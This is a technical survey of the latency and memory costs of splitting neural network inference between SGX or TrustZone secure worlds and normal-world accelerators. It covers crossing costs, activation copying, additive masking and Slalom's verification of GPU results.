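# Latency and memory costs of splitting neural network inference between secure and normal worlds

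## What is split, and where the time goes

Split inference is a way of running a trained neural network on hardware that the network's owner does not control. Part of the network runs inside a protected region of the device, which hides it from the device's user and operating system. The rest runs on the ordinary processor or on an accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or neural processing unit (NPU), which does matrix arithmetic much faster than a general-purpose CPU. Splitting the network slows inference because data has to pass back and forth between the two sides, and the protected side is slow and short of memory.

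Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, list privacy, lower latency and offline use as reasons to run neural networks on phones. But this puts a company's model on a device that belongs to someone else. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note that the model may have cost millions of dollars to develop in *TZ-LLM*, which presents a system for protecting language models on mobile devices. They cite an earlier survey in which most mobile apps shipped their models with no protection. Other apps encrypt the model file, but the processor has to decrypt the contents before it can use them, and anyone who controls the operating system can then copy them out of memory.

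Shielding aims to leave the device's owner no better off than a cloud customer, who can send inputs and read answers but cannot inspect the network itself. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) compared these two levels of access across twelve combinations of network and dataset. An attacker who could read the whole network ended up with a copy about four times as accurate as one built from the answers alone.

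The owner mainly wants to hide the weights, the numbers fixed by training. A network is a chain of layers, and each layer combines its weights with a list of incoming numbers and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they differ for every input. A fully connected layer with *p* inputs and *q* outputs has *p* × *q* weights and does one multiplication per weight. A convolutional layer slides a small window across an image and reuses the same weights at every position, so it has few weights but does many multiplications. With a window of *k* × *k*, an image of *h* × *w* points, *a* input channels and *b* output channels, it needs *k*² · *h* · *w* · *a* · *b* multiplications.

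Both kinds of layer are linear, meaning they only multiply and add. The steps between them are non-linear, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. These steps take very little time. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) reports that they account for about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image classifier with 138.4 million weights, on a single CPU thread. Nearly all the work is in the linear layers, which are also the work accelerators do best, so most designs try to move as much of it as they safely can out of the protected side.

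### SGX and TrustZone

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor and its memory that the device's operating system cannot read or alter. Most of the evidence on splitting comes from Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and Arm TrustZone. Arm calls the protected side of TrustZone the secure world and the ordinary side the normal world, and these terms fit SGX well enough too.

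SGX gives one program a protected region called an enclave. The processor keeps the enclave's memory encrypted and decrypts each word only as it enters a CPU register. The enclave can also produce a signed record of the code it contains, so a model owner can check that code before sending any weights to the enclave. All the enclaves on a machine share a limited pool of secure memory called the enclave page cache.

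*On The Performance of ARM TrustZone* (Amacher and Schiavoni, 2019) describes how TrustZone divides the whole machine into a secure world and a normal world. An extra address bit marks each memory access as secure or non-secure, and a hardware controller blocks non-secure requests for secure memory. A small operating system, often the open-source OP-TEE, runs in the secure world and hosts programs called trusted applications. When an ordinary program needs one of them, the kernel issues a secure monitor call. A monitor then saves the processor's registers, changes the bit and restores the other world's registers. Each such switch is a crossing, and two crossings make a round trip. Researchers often time these operations on a Raspberry Pi 3, which runs the software but, as *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) points out, lacks the controller that enforces the memory separation. Timings from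 that board therefore measure the software's overhead on hardware without full protection.

Neither environment traditionally comes with an accelerator. SGX is a CPU feature, so a GPU connected over the bus lies outside the enclave. According to Park and Lin's *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (2021), TrustZone hardware can isolate a GPU, but the GPU's software is an obstacle. The runtime library for Arm's Mali GPUs is a 48 MB binary that depends on a full operating system, and such software has known security holes. Moving it into the secure world would weaken that world's security, which depends on keeping its code small. Wang and colleagues explain that device makers assign the NPU to the normal world at startup because ordinary apps need it for jobs like photo retouching and text recognition. They estimate that the driver for the NPU they used, together with the parts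 of Linux it relies on, exceeds 60,000 lines of code. Some recent systems, including theirs, do make an accelerator work for the secure world.

### The fifty-fold slowdown

Papers on splitting usually justify it on the grounds that a whole network runs up to about 50 times slower in a CPU enclave than on a GPU. The figure goes back to Tramèr and Boneh, who ran MobileNet, a small image classifier, at 16 images per second in an SGX enclave and 900 on a high-end Nvidia card, a factor of 56. They used only a single CPU thread in the enclave, so the gap reflects the lack of a GPU at least as much as the overhead of protection.

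Later measurements on image classifiers gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues tested three networks on a desktop with an Intel Core i7-8700 and an Nvidia GTX 1080, and found that they ran roughly 37 to 76 times faster on the GPU than in the enclave. In the enclave, the networks processed between 1.55 and 7.67 images per second, while a real-time service needs about 30.

For language models the factor varies more. In *SecureInfer*, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) ran a version of Llama 2 cut down to four layers and got 17.40 tokens (word pieces) per second on a GPU, 2.23 on a CPU and 1.81 in an enclave. By these figures, moving from the GPU to the CPU made inference nearly eight times slower, while moving from the CPU into the enclave reduced speed by only about a fifth. The enclave figure needs some caution because they list a Core i9-14900KF processor, which came out after Intel had dropped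 SGX from its Core line. On a Rockchip board, Wang and colleagues needed 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on the CPU alone. Using the NPU made that stage 12.5 times faster, but made generating the answer, one token at a time, only 1.3 times faster. The gain from using an accelerator therefore depends on the kind of work as well as on the hardware.

Memory, as well as speed, can be a problem when the whole network runs inside the enclave. *Amulet* (2025) omits the Transformer, the type of network behind language models, from its whole-enclave comparison because the model needed more memory than the test machine's enclave had.

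### Five ways to cut a four-layer network

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the possible ways to split a network with a toy example of four layers: a convolution (Conv1), a ReLU (ReLU1), a second convolution (Conv2) and a second ReLU (ReLU2). The part that runs in the secure world is called the shielded part, and the rest is the offloaded part. Computation passes from one world to the other at a partition point. Suppose the input is a photograph that starts in the normal world, and the answer has to end up there too.

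One approach is to shield the last layers, as in DarkneTZ, an early TrustZone design. Conv1 and ReLU1 run on the accelerator, and their activations pass into the secure world, where Conv2 and ReLU2 complete the inference. Only a label leaves the secure world.

When the secure world shields the first layers, it takes in the photograph and passes the activations of ReLU1 to Conv2 and ReLU2, which run unprotected. *Confidential Inference via Ternary Model Partitioning* (2018) describes such a design for SGX. The layers inside the enclave caused an overhead of 1.64 to 2.54 times, measured against the same network without SGX, and the layers outside ran at their usual speed.

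Some designs shield only the non-linear steps. ReLU1 and ReLU2 stay in the secure world, and both convolutions run on the accelerator. This puts almost all the arithmetic on fast hardware but exposes the weights to the normal world, so the design has to disguise them first and correct the results afterwards. ShadowNet did this for image networks. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split in recent systems for language models. Every linear layer requires a round trip between the two worlds, and a deep network has dozens of these layers.

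*A private branch beside a public network.* All four layers run in the normal world, in a version that is either already public or deliberately weakened. A small private branch in the secure world uses the activations of ReLU1 and ReLU2 to correct the answer. *MirrorNet* (2023) saves time by sending activations only into the secure world. TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues propose, also sends the branch's results back to the public layers.

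Some layers, here Conv2 and ReLU2, run on the company's own server, and their weights never reach the device. The device sends ReLU1's activations to the server over the network and receives the answer.

| Cut | Protected side | Device's ordinary side | Passages per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layers shielded | Conv2, ReLU2 | Conv1, ReLU1 | 2 crossings |
| First layers shielded | Conv1, ReLU1 | Conv2, ReLU2 | 2 crossings |
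| Non-linear steps shielded | ReLU1, ReLU2 | Conv1, Conv2, weights disguised | 4 crossings |
| Private branch, inward traffic | Small extra branch | All four layers | 4 crossings, activations moving one way |
| Layers on a server | Conv2, ReLU2 | Conv1, ReLU1 | 1 network round trip |

Some designs shield the weights with the largest absolute values, or layers picked at random. Splits that add little overhead tend to protect the model poorly. When Zhang and colleagues attacked five published designs with the help of public pretrained networks, the stolen copies were 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate as copies made from the model's outputs alone. Security therefore limits how much a designer can speed up inference by shielding less.

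### The cost equation

Nayan and colleagues write total inference time as GPU time plus enclave time plus CPU time plus an overhead for transitions between them. That last term lumps together several costs that behave quite differently. Separating them gives

**total time = S + N + n·c + D/B + M + P**

- *S* is the time spent computing in the secure world.
- *N* is the time spent computing in the normal world, accelerator included.
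- *n* is the number of crossings and *c* the cost of each.
- *D* is the number of bytes that move between the worlds and *B* the bandwidth available to them.
- *M* is masking, the work of hiding activations or weights behind secret random values before they leave the secure world and of removing those values from the results.
- *P* is secure paging. When enclaves outgrow the enclave page cache, the system encrypts some of their pages out to ordinary memory, then checks and decrypts them on return.

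Crossings and bytes need separate terms because each transfer takes a fixed amount of time plus an amount that depends on its size. *MirrorNet* tested buffers of different sizes and found that the time to switch into the secure world rose linearly with buffer size. A hundred small transfers will therefore take longer than one large transfer of the same total size. A designer can reduce the two terms separately, by crossing less often or by sending less data.

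The slowest step varies a great deal between systems. *Serdab* (2020) divides a network between two enclaves, and computation took 1.1 to 7.2 seconds per frame while transmission took 0.01 to 0.12 seconds. In TEESlice, the enclave took about 61% of the time, moving data took 36%, and the GPU took under 3% despite doing most of the arithmetic, so a faster GPU would have saved almost no time. Paging can take longer than everything else. In one experiment with fully connected layers in *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments* (2021), loading the weights into the enclave took 1.102 seconds and the computation took 0.028 seconds.

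The equation also applies to a cut between device and server. *Privacy-preserving Security Inference Towards Cloud-Edge Collaborative Using Differential Privacy* (2022) defines total latency as the computing time on each side plus the time to upload the activations and download the result. In this case, *S* is the server's computing time, *B* is the network's bandwidth, and *c* is the network's fixed delay.

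A plain sum assumes that each step waits for the one before it. This is mostly true of *S* and *N* within a single input, since a layer needs the previous layer's output before it can start. With a stream of video frames, one side can work on the first frame while the other works on the second, as in *Serdab*. The slowest stage then sets the frame rate, although each frame still takes at least as long to process as it would without the overlap.

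Loading and decryption overlap with computation more easily. The order in which a network uses its weights is known in advance, so Wang and colleagues fetch and decrypt the next weights while the processor works with the current ones. Overlap can hide only the shorter of two tasks. In the fully connected example above, perfect overlap would save at most 0.028 seconds out of 1.13. Transfers over the bus to a GPU can also run alongside other work, and *MirageNet* (2026) lists them as overlapped in its breakdown of added latency. A design can remove part of *M* from the latency by preparing random masks before the input arrives. Crossings are the hardest to hide. TrustZone switches worlds one core at a time, so other cores can keep working, but the switching core does no useful work. On a microcontroller with few spare cycles, a finely divided network stalls at every crossing, according to *Verifiable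 and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026).

### Peak secure memory

Memory needs its own sum, taken at the worst moment of the run:

**peak secure memory = shielded weights + live activations + masks + runtime code**

The weights are usually the largest item. VGG16's 138.4 million weights take about 550 MB at four bytes each, and a quarter of that at one byte each. If a design loads one layer at a time, only the weights in secure memory at that moment count. Live activations are those that a later step still needs. For a language model they include the key-value cache, the stored attention data for earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. Masks count only while they are in secure memory. Tramèr and Boneh encrypt the precomputed values that undo their masks, store them outside secure memory, and load them when needed, which saves space but adds traffic.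 Runtime code is the software that executes the layers.

The proportions depend on the device. For Llama 3 with 8 billion one-byte weights, Wang and colleagues count a total of 8.4 GB, including about 8 GB for the weights. A microcontroller may have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory, which must hold a complete inference engine as well as the shielded weights, however few layers the designer protects. If the total exceeds the available secure memory, an SGX enclave keeps running but starts to page, which increases *P*. A TrustZone application has to fit, so the designer must shield less of the model or load the weights in pieces.

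## The cost of switching between worlds

Published values of *c*, the time for one crossing in the cost equation, range from about a microsecond to about a millisecond. Much of that range is due to differences in hardware, but some of it arises because some researchers timed only the switch itself, while others timed the whole path from an ordinary program to a function on the protected side.

### Calling into an SGX enclave

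An enclave runs with the privileges of an ordinary program, so an application can enter it without going through the operating system. Intel's development kit makes this look like a normal function call. A call into the enclave is an ecall, and a call from the enclave to code outside is an ocall. A split network makes an ecall when the normal world passes activations to a shielded layer, or an ocall when the enclave controls the inference and offloads a layer to the GPU.

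Weisse, Bertacco and Austin (2017), in *Regaining Lost Cycles with HotCalls*, describe the steps of an ecall, a call into the enclave. Wrapper code generated by Intel's tools first packs the arguments into a block of ordinary memory. It looks up the enclave, takes a lock and finds a free thread control structure, a record that admits one thread to the enclave. It saves the processor's vector registers, checks for floating-point errors and then issues the entry instruction, EENTER. The processor then turns off debugging and tracing, checks the enclave's control structures, stores the application's registers and loads the enclave's. Inside the enclave, more wrapper code confirms that the argument block lies entirely outside enclave memory and calls the requested function. When the function finishes, the exit instruction, EEXIT, reverses the switch. An ocall goes through the same stages starting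 from inside the enclave. It exits, runs the outside code and re-enters.

Weisse and colleagues timed the switch into an enclave and back by calling an enclave function that did nothing. They ran each test 200,000 times on a 4 GHz Skylake processor. Enclave code could not read the processor's cycle counter, so they could only time the round trip. With the relevant data already in the cache, the median was 8,640 cycles, and nearly every run fell within a hundred cycles of that. When they emptied the cache before each call, the median rose to 14,170 cycles, and individual calls took between 12,500 and 17,000. Ocalls, which go from the enclave to normal code and back, took about as long, at 8,314 cycles with the data in the cache and 14,160 with the cache emptied. An ordinary system call takes about 150 cycles.

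At 4 GHz, a round trip of 8,640 cycles takes about 2.2 microseconds, so a hundred take about 0.2 milliseconds, or about 0.35 milliseconds with a cold cache.

Other measurements of empty calls are of the same order. *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) reports 7,636 cycles for an ecall and 5,908 for an ocall. Much of the time is spent in the wrapper code rather than the hardware. *Fides* (2025) compares real SGX with Intel's simulation mode, which runs the same program without hardware protection. An empty ecall took 10.46 microseconds on real SGX and 7.62 in simulation. Both figures are higher than the other measurements, but the 2.84-microsecond difference between them is close to what other researchers found for the entry and exit instructions alone.

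### How security updates raised the price

Those instructions became slower in 2018. Intel was responding to Spectre and Foreshadow, two attacks that could extract secrets from enclaves, and part of its response was new microcode, the low-level program inside the processor that carries out complex instructions. Weichbrodt, Aublin and Kapitza (2018), in *sgx-perf*, timed EENTER and EEXIT without the wrapper code, on one machine in three states:

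| State of the machine | Cycles per round trip | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 5,850 | 2.13 µs |
| After the Spectre updates | 10,170 | 3.85 µs |
| After the Foreshadow update as well | 13,100 | 4.89 µs |

The cycle counts and times imply a clock speed of about 2.7 GHz. On a 4 GHz processor like the one in the HotCalls tests, 13,100 cycles would take 3.3 microseconds.

Svenningsson, Paladi and Vahidi (2021), in *Speeding up enclave transitions for IO-intensive applications*, timed complete ecalls under successive microcode versions and found a similar rise. Calls became about 111% slower with a warm cache and 58% slower with a cold one. The percentage is lower with a cold cache probably because much of a cold call is spent waiting for memory. The oldest microcode version is from November 2017 and the newest from March 2019, according to their companion paper, *Faster enclave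 transitions for IO-intensive network applications* (2021).

The updates slow programs that constantly cross the enclave boundary. Weichbrodt and colleagues tested a cryptographic library that an automatic tool had split between an enclave and the outside. One function, which ran for about 3 microseconds, accounted for 99.5% of the calls into the enclave. The split library signed certificates at 23% of the unprotected library's speed before the updates, 17% after the Spectre updates and 15% after both. Work inside the enclave may have slowed too. *Stress-SGX* (2019) ran 54 stress tests inside and outside enclaves and found no difference in speed before the January 2018 microcode update. After it, 27 of the tests performed differently in the enclave. Intel does not disclose what its microcode changes, so the cause is hard to identify.

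Newer processors seem to have recovered most of the loss. *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) reports 6,144 cycles, or 1.6 microseconds, for entry and exit on a recent Intel Xeon 6787P. That is close to the 5,850 cycles of the unpatched 2018 machine. The figure excludes the wrapper code, so it is not comparable to the 8,640 cycles of a complete call.

Cloud services increasingly protect a whole virtual machine instead of a single program, and enclaves inside such a machine take longer to enter. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) reports 10 to 12 microseconds per ecall or ocall for NestedSGX, an earlier system that runs enclaves this way.

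### Crossing into TrustZone

A TrustZone call takes a longer route, because an ordinary program cannot enter the secure world by itself. With OP-TEE, the program first opens a session with a trusted application, and can then send it any number of commands. Each command goes to a driver in the normal world's kernel. *MATEE* (2026), a proposal for hardening OP-TEE, explains that the driver packs up the request and issues a secure monitor call, and OP-TEE then assigns an idle thread to handle it. Between these two steps, the monitor swaps one world's registers for the other's. The monitor runs at the highest of the processor's four privilege levels, according to *iperfTZ* (2019), a study of networking from the secure world. Finally, OP-TEE passes the command to the trusted application. This is the fourth handoff since the program sent the command, and the answer goes back the same way.

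Neural networks add a little overhead to switching. Fast CPU code for matrix arithmetic relies on vector registers, which hold several numbers at once, and OP-TEE saves them only if the programmer has compiled in support. *TEE-X* (2026), a system for running large vision models in TrustZone, reports that the first vector instruction after a switch triggers an interrupt that marks the registers as in use, and that OP-TEE then has to store them at the next switch.

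Amacher and Schiavoni timed calls to an almost empty trusted application on a Raspberry Pi 3B. Entering the secure world took 110 microseconds and returning took 47, so a round trip took about 157. Reading the clock from the secure world also requires a switch, which inflates these figures somewhat. *WaTZ* (2022), which describes a system for running WebAssembly programs in TrustZone, allows for that delay and reports 86 microseconds to enter and 20 to return.

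A bare world switch is much quicker than a full OP-TEE call. *ReZone* (2022) measured an average of 5.7 microseconds. The boards differ, but the gap suggests that most of an OP-TEE call's time is taken up by the driver, scheduling and privilege changes around the switch. In *MicroTEE* (2019), an experimental secure operating system, a trusted application took 2.002 milliseconds to make a secure monitor call and regain control. The paper attributes this to the several context switches within each world switch, but OP-TEE has these too, so they do not explain the tenfold difference between the two systems. A designer who expects to switch often should time the switches on the actual board and software.

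Arm's microcontrollers switch worlds in hardware, while its larger processors need a software monitor, according to *Developing Secure Services for IoT with OP-TEE* (2019). *uTango* (2021) builds several isolated worlds on one of these microcontrollers. Switching between them took exactly 215 cycles in all 1,000 measurements, including the time its small kernel needs to save registers, reset the memory protection and choose what runs next. This is a fortieth of the cycles of an SGX round trip, but at 40 MHz it still takes 5.4 microseconds.

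Switching between worlds also uses energy, which matters for battery-powered devices. Amacher and Schiavoni measured up to about 44 microjoules (12.1 nanowatt-hours) per empty call. At that rate, a hundred calls would use as much energy as their board uses when idle for 5.6 milliseconds.

### Calls without a switch

Since the switch is slow, one solution is to keep a thread running on each side and have the two communicate through ordinary shared memory, so that neither has to enter or leave the enclave. Weisse and colleagues call their version HotCalls. The calling thread takes a lock, writes down the data and the number of the function to run, sets a "go" flag and releases the lock. A thread on the other side keeps checking the flag. Once the flag is set, that thread runs the function, leaves the result in shared memory and marks the job as done.

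More than 78% of these calls took less than 620 cycles, or 0.16 microseconds, and 99.97% finished within 1,400. They were 13 to 27 times faster than the standard calls. Svenningsson and colleagues found a similar ratio, about 20, for their own library. Microcode updates barely affected that library because its calls do not use the instructions that the updates slowed down.

Switchless calls keep one logical core fully busy, because the waiting thread runs even when there is nothing to do. Weisse and colleagues reason that using the core for an extra worker thread could at best have doubled a program's throughput, so switchless calls are the better use of it only if they more than double throughput. They did in the tests, where the database memcached, running in an enclave, went from 66,500 requests per second to 162,000.

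Memcached made about 200,000 enclave calls per second, and switching took up 42% of a core. An image classifier that handles 30 pictures per second with a hundred round trips each makes only 3,000, so switching would take up about 0.65% of a core. Polling therefore saves much less here, and it occupies a core that could be doing arithmetic. Lutsch, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Second Generation of Intel SGX for Machine Learning Workloads*, ran the image classifier VGG19 in an enclave and found that four threads made it 3.8 times faster than one, so each extra core adds nearly its full speed. If a shielded part could use all four cores of a processor but the normal-world thread occupies one while it polls for the answer, the shielded computation takes about a third longer. A hundred switchless calls save about 0.2 milliseconds, so polling saves time overall only if the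 shielded part would take less than about 0.6 milliseconds on four cores. If the core would otherwise sit idle, polling is easier to justify, and its main drawback is the power it uses.

Some designs poll only part of the time. HotCalls can put the waiting thread to sleep after an idle period, and the next caller must wake it. *SGX Switchless Calls Made Configless* (2023) describes the version in Intel's development kit, in which the enclave places its requests in a pool of tasks in ordinary memory. According to Svenningsson and colleagues, recent versions of the kit use ordinary calls when the enclave is mostly idle and switchless calls under load.

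### Costs that an empty call leaves out

Timing an empty function misses how a crossing slows the computation on either side, because an empty function uses almost no data. Processors keep recent address translations in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) so that they don't have to look up the same physical addresses again. *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (2022) explains that SGX flushes an enclave's entries whenever the enclave exits. After re-entry, the processor must look up each page again and check it against a protected table. The code that ran outside has also pushed some of the enclave's data out of the cache, and fetching it back is slower than usual because the processor has to decrypt it. Weisse and colleagues measured 400 cycles for a read from enclave memory that missed the cache, compared with 308 for one from ordinary memory.

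These effects can take more time than the switch itself. In Technion's *Exitless system calls for SGX enclaves*, enclave programs ran up to twice as slowly as normal ones after receiving large network requests, and up to six times as slowly when following linked lists, even excluding the direct time spent switching. Linked lists are close to the worst case, since each step may land on a different page. A neural network mostly reads its weights in order, and a 4 KB page holds 1,024 four-byte weights. One slow lookup therefore covers all the weights on a page, so the slowdown for a large layer should be far smaller. TrustZone avoids the flush because its TLB entries are labelled by world, so entries for both worlds can stay in place.

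Waking a thread can take longer than either. A CPU core that is idle while an accelerator works may go into a deep sleep. *Energy Efficiency Features of the Intel Skylake-SP Processor* (2019) reports that waking such a core takes 33 to 42 microseconds, and sometimes 55 if it is on a second processor. A 33-microsecond wake-up takes as long as fifteen empty ecalls. Weichbrodt and colleagues also note that a thread cannot sleep inside an enclave. A thread that has to wait for a lock makes an ocall to sleep outside, and the thread that releases the lock makes another to wake it. Dividing a small layer among several enclave threads can therefore add crossings that are not in the network's plan. Lutsch and colleagues found that for their smaller networks, coordinating threads took more time than the extra cores saved.

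Interrupts also force an enclave to exit, but they add little time. In one test, Weichbrodt and colleagues recorded about 11.5 interrupts during a 45-millisecond enclave computation. On the recent Xeon, an interrupt that also ran a small monitoring program took about 2.8 microseconds. At that rate, the interrupts would add less than 0.1% to the running time.

### When crossings matter

| Round trip | Time for one | Time for a hundred |
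|---|---|---|
| SGX, switchless call (Weisse and colleagues) | 0.16 µs | 0.016 ms |
| SGX, complete call, warm cache (Weisse and colleagues) | 2.2 µs | 0.22 ms |
| SGX, complete call, cold cache (Weisse and colleagues) | 3.5 µs | 0.35 ms |
| SGX, entry and exit only, after the 2018 updates (Weichbrodt and colleagues) | 4.9 µs | 0.49 ms |
| OP-TEE call (*WaTZ*) | 106 µs | 10.6 ms |
| OP-TEE call, Raspberry Pi 3B (Amacher and Schiavoni) | 157 µs | 15.7 ms |

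Whether these times matter depends on how much computation the network does per crossing. Lutsch and colleagues ran three networks in enclaves, with one round trip per input, which they put at about 4 microseconds. The smallest network, with layers of 784, 100 and 10 values, needs only 5 to 7 microseconds of computation but took 13.7 in a second-generation SGX enclave. The round trip took more than half as long as the computation, and other overheads added 3 to 5 microseconds. On the same machine, a simplified AlexNet, an early image classifier, took 31.5 milliseconds and VGG19 took 410, so the round trip was about 0.01% of the total for AlexNet and 0.001% for VGG19.

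The small network gives a rough break-even point for a single layer. It does 79,400 multiplications, so that CPU can do about 45,000 to 64,000 in 4 microseconds. For a layer with fewer than that, switching worlds takes longer than the computation. A typical convolution needs far more. With a 3 × 3 window, a 56 × 56 image and 64 channels in and out, it needs about 116 million multiplications, which would take 7 to 10 milliseconds at the same speed.

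Switching between worlds takes a larger share of inference time when an accelerator is used, because the accelerator speeds up the computation but not the switch. MobileNet took about 62 milliseconds per image in Tramèr and Boneh's enclave, so a hundred SGX round trips would have added less than half a percent. On their GPU it took 1.1 milliseconds, and the same hundred round trips would have added a fifth. This overhead most affects designs that shield only the non-linear steps, because they make a round trip at every linear layer.

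In TrustZone, world switches can add significant delay even without an accelerator. A service that processes 30 images per second has 33 milliseconds for each, and at the Raspberry Pi's rate, a hundred calls per image would take almost half of that time. The overhead is proportionally smaller for longer operations. *ReZone*'s extra isolation made the switch itself 13 times slower, but a set of nine OP-TEE benchmarks ran only 2.3 times slower on average, and those that did more work per call slowed down least.

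Microcontrollers switch between worlds in few cycles but have little time to spare. A 40 MHz chip that runs a small network once per millisecond to control a motor has 40,000 cycles for each run. Two hundred crossings at *uTango*'s 215 cycles each would take 43,000.

A designer with a hard deadline like this one needs to know the slowest crossing time, but most benchmarks report the median. Weisse and colleagues discarded the 200 to 300 runs in each test that an interrupt had disturbed, which is reasonable for measuring the typical time but removes the cases that would miss a deadline. Interrupts also delay secure threads in OP-TEE. As *MATEE* explains, when an interrupt belongs to the normal world, the secure thread pauses until the normal world has handled it, so the delay depends on an operating system that the secure world does not control. Secure work can also delay the normal world.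 Amacher and Schiavoni found that trusted applications busy on every core starved ordinary programs of processor time, including the script meant to record the temperature.

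## Copying and masking activations

The calls timed so far carried no data. In a split network, a layer's activations must be copied at each crossing, and if they are secret, the secure world must mask them before they leave. Copying (*D/B* in the cost equation) and masking (*M*) together usually add far more time than the switch.

### The route to the accelerator

When the secure world computes a ReLU and a GPU runs the next layer, a convolution, the activations must first leave secure memory, which the GPU cannot read. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes their route out of a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine. The processor copies the activations into shared memory, which is ordinary memory that outside devices can also read. They then cross the PCIe bus, which connects the processor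 to the graphics card, into the GPU's own memory. After the GPU computes the convolution, the result returns over the bus to shared memory, and the processor copies it back into secure memory. A round trip therefore takes four copies. Activations that leave an SGX enclave follow a similar route through ordinary memory.

Chen and colleagues used a server with an Nvidia H20 GPU and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which provide such virtual machines. The copy between secure and shared memory ran at up to 32 GB per second, and the bus transfer at about 15 GB per second. The bus can go faster only from memory that the program has locked in place for the GPU, and a TDX machine cannot lock its shared region this way. If the two steps run one after the other, the combined rate is about 10 GB per second.

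The amount of data depends on the shape of the layer. For a convolutional layer,

**activation size = height × width × channels × bytes per number**

A 56 × 56 activation with 64 channels and four bytes per number takes up about 0.8 MB. At 10 GB per second, sending it takes roughly 80 microseconds, and bringing back an output of the same shape takes another 80. An empty SGX call takes about 2.2 microseconds, so the two copies together take about seventy times as long as the switch. Offloading the layer can still save time, because by the earlier estimate an enclave would take 7 to 10 milliseconds to compute this convolution.

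For a Transformer layer,

**activation size = tokens × hidden size × bytes per number**

The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a count called the hidden size. At two bytes per number, the activations take up 4.2 MB for a 512-token prompt and 8 KB for a single token. Inside the layer, the feed-forward block expands each token to 14,336 numbers, or 14.7 MB for the same prompt.

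### Hiding activations with a random mask

Anyone who controls the device can read shared memory, so a design that keeps activations secret must disguise them. The usual method is additive masking. Here, *x* is the activations, *W* is the layer's weights and *r* is the mask, a list of secret random numbers.

1. Before the input arrives, the secure world chooses *r* and computes *rW*.
2. When *x* is ready, it sends *x* + *r* to the accelerator.
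3. The accelerator multiplies by the weights and returns (*x* + *r*)*W*.
4. The secure world subtracts *rW*, which leaves *xW*, the result it wanted.

**(x + r)W − rW = xW**

Additive masking only works for linear layers. If the activation *x* is −2 and the mask *r* is 5, the masked value is 3, and a ReLU leaves both 3 and 5 unchanged. Subtracting the second from the first gives −2, but the correct answer is 0. Non-linear steps therefore stay in the secure world, and the activations must return there after every linear layer, except in schemes that keep data masked across several layers.

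The mask hides *x* completely only if every masked value is equally likely whatever *x* is. No mask can achieve this for ordinary decimal numbers, because they have no upper limit. Designs therefore round activations and weights to whole numbers and work modulo a prime, so values wrap to zero when they reach it. If the prime is 101, *x* = 7, *r* = 60 and the weight is 3, the accelerator receives 67, which on its own reveals nothing about *x*. It returns 201, which wraps to 100. The secure world has stored 3 × 60 = 180, which wraps to 79, and subtracts this from 100 to get 21, the correct product.

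Tramèr and Boneh multiply each number by 256, round it, and do the arithmetic modulo a prime just below 2²⁴. The rounding lowered the accuracy of their image classifiers by at most half a percentage point. This method also requires the GPU to calculate in double precision, which adds to its work.

### What the mask costs

Masking requires little arithmetic in the secure world, with one addition for each number sent and one subtraction for each number received. For the 56 × 56 convolution, that is about 401,000 operations, compared with 116 million multiplications to compute the layer. Masking takes longer than the arithmetic alone because the numbers must also be read and written. Tramèr and Boneh found that masking was slow in SGX because it added traffic to enclave memory.

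Storage is a bigger problem because the secure world can regenerate *r* from a short seed but has to keep *rW*, which is as large as the layer's output. The linear layers of VGG16 produce 13.6 million numbers per image, which take up about 54 MB at four bytes each. A thousand images would need 54 GB. Slalom keeps these values outside the enclave, and Tramèr and Boneh say that the machine needs either plenty of ordinary memory or a fast solid-state drive to supply them in time.

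Each query needs a fresh mask, and computing *rW* takes as many multiplications as the layer itself, so masking moves this work earlier without reducing it. Tramèr and Boneh recommend masking where requests arrive irregularly and the enclave can prepare masks between them. An enclave that is always busy and prepares its own masks would gain nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model's provider can compute *rW* instead, but the provider then has to send tens of megabytes for every image.

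### Slalom

Tramèr and Boneh introduced this way of splitting a network in Slalom. An SGX enclave on a desktop processor sends every linear layer to an Nvidia Titan XP and computes the non-linear steps itself. The enclave also checks the GPU's results, because whoever runs the GPU could return false ones. It keeps a secret random list *s* and the precomputed product *Ws*, where *W* is the layer's weights. When the GPU returns *y* as its result for *xW*, the layer's input times its weights, the enclave tests whether *y* · *s* equals *x* · *Ws*. This takes one multiplication for each number in *x* and *y*. With two such tests per layer, the chance that a wrong result goes undetected in a 50-layer network is below one in 22 billion.

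Tramèr and Boneh put Slalom's traffic for VGG16 at over 50 MB per image. VGG16's linear layers take in 9.1 million numbers and produce 13.6 million, so counting both directions at four bytes per number gives about 91 MB. The number of weights is a poor guide to this traffic. MobileNet has 4.2 million weights, about a thirtieth of VGG16's, but its layers take in and produce a total of 10.5 million numbers, nearly half as many as VGG16's.

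With both masking and checking, Slalom processed 4 to 11 times as many images per second as an enclave running the whole network. The gains for two of the networks were:

| Network | Checking only | Masking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3× | 13.0× | 10.7× |
| MobileNet, fused | 6.4× | 5.0× | 4.1× |

The fused MobileNet leaves out some non-linear steps so that pairs of layers can go to the GPU together. It gains less than VGG16 because it does fewer multiplications for each number it moves. For VGG16, adding masks to a system that already checked its results nearly doubled the time per image. The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time, and checking and masking in the enclave took most of the rest.

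VGG16's gain is partly due to paging, which slowed the comparison enclave because the network is several times larger than the test machine's secure memory. When Tramèr and Boneh repeated the test on the same processor without SGX, masking and checking together gave a gain of 8.1 times instead of 10.7.

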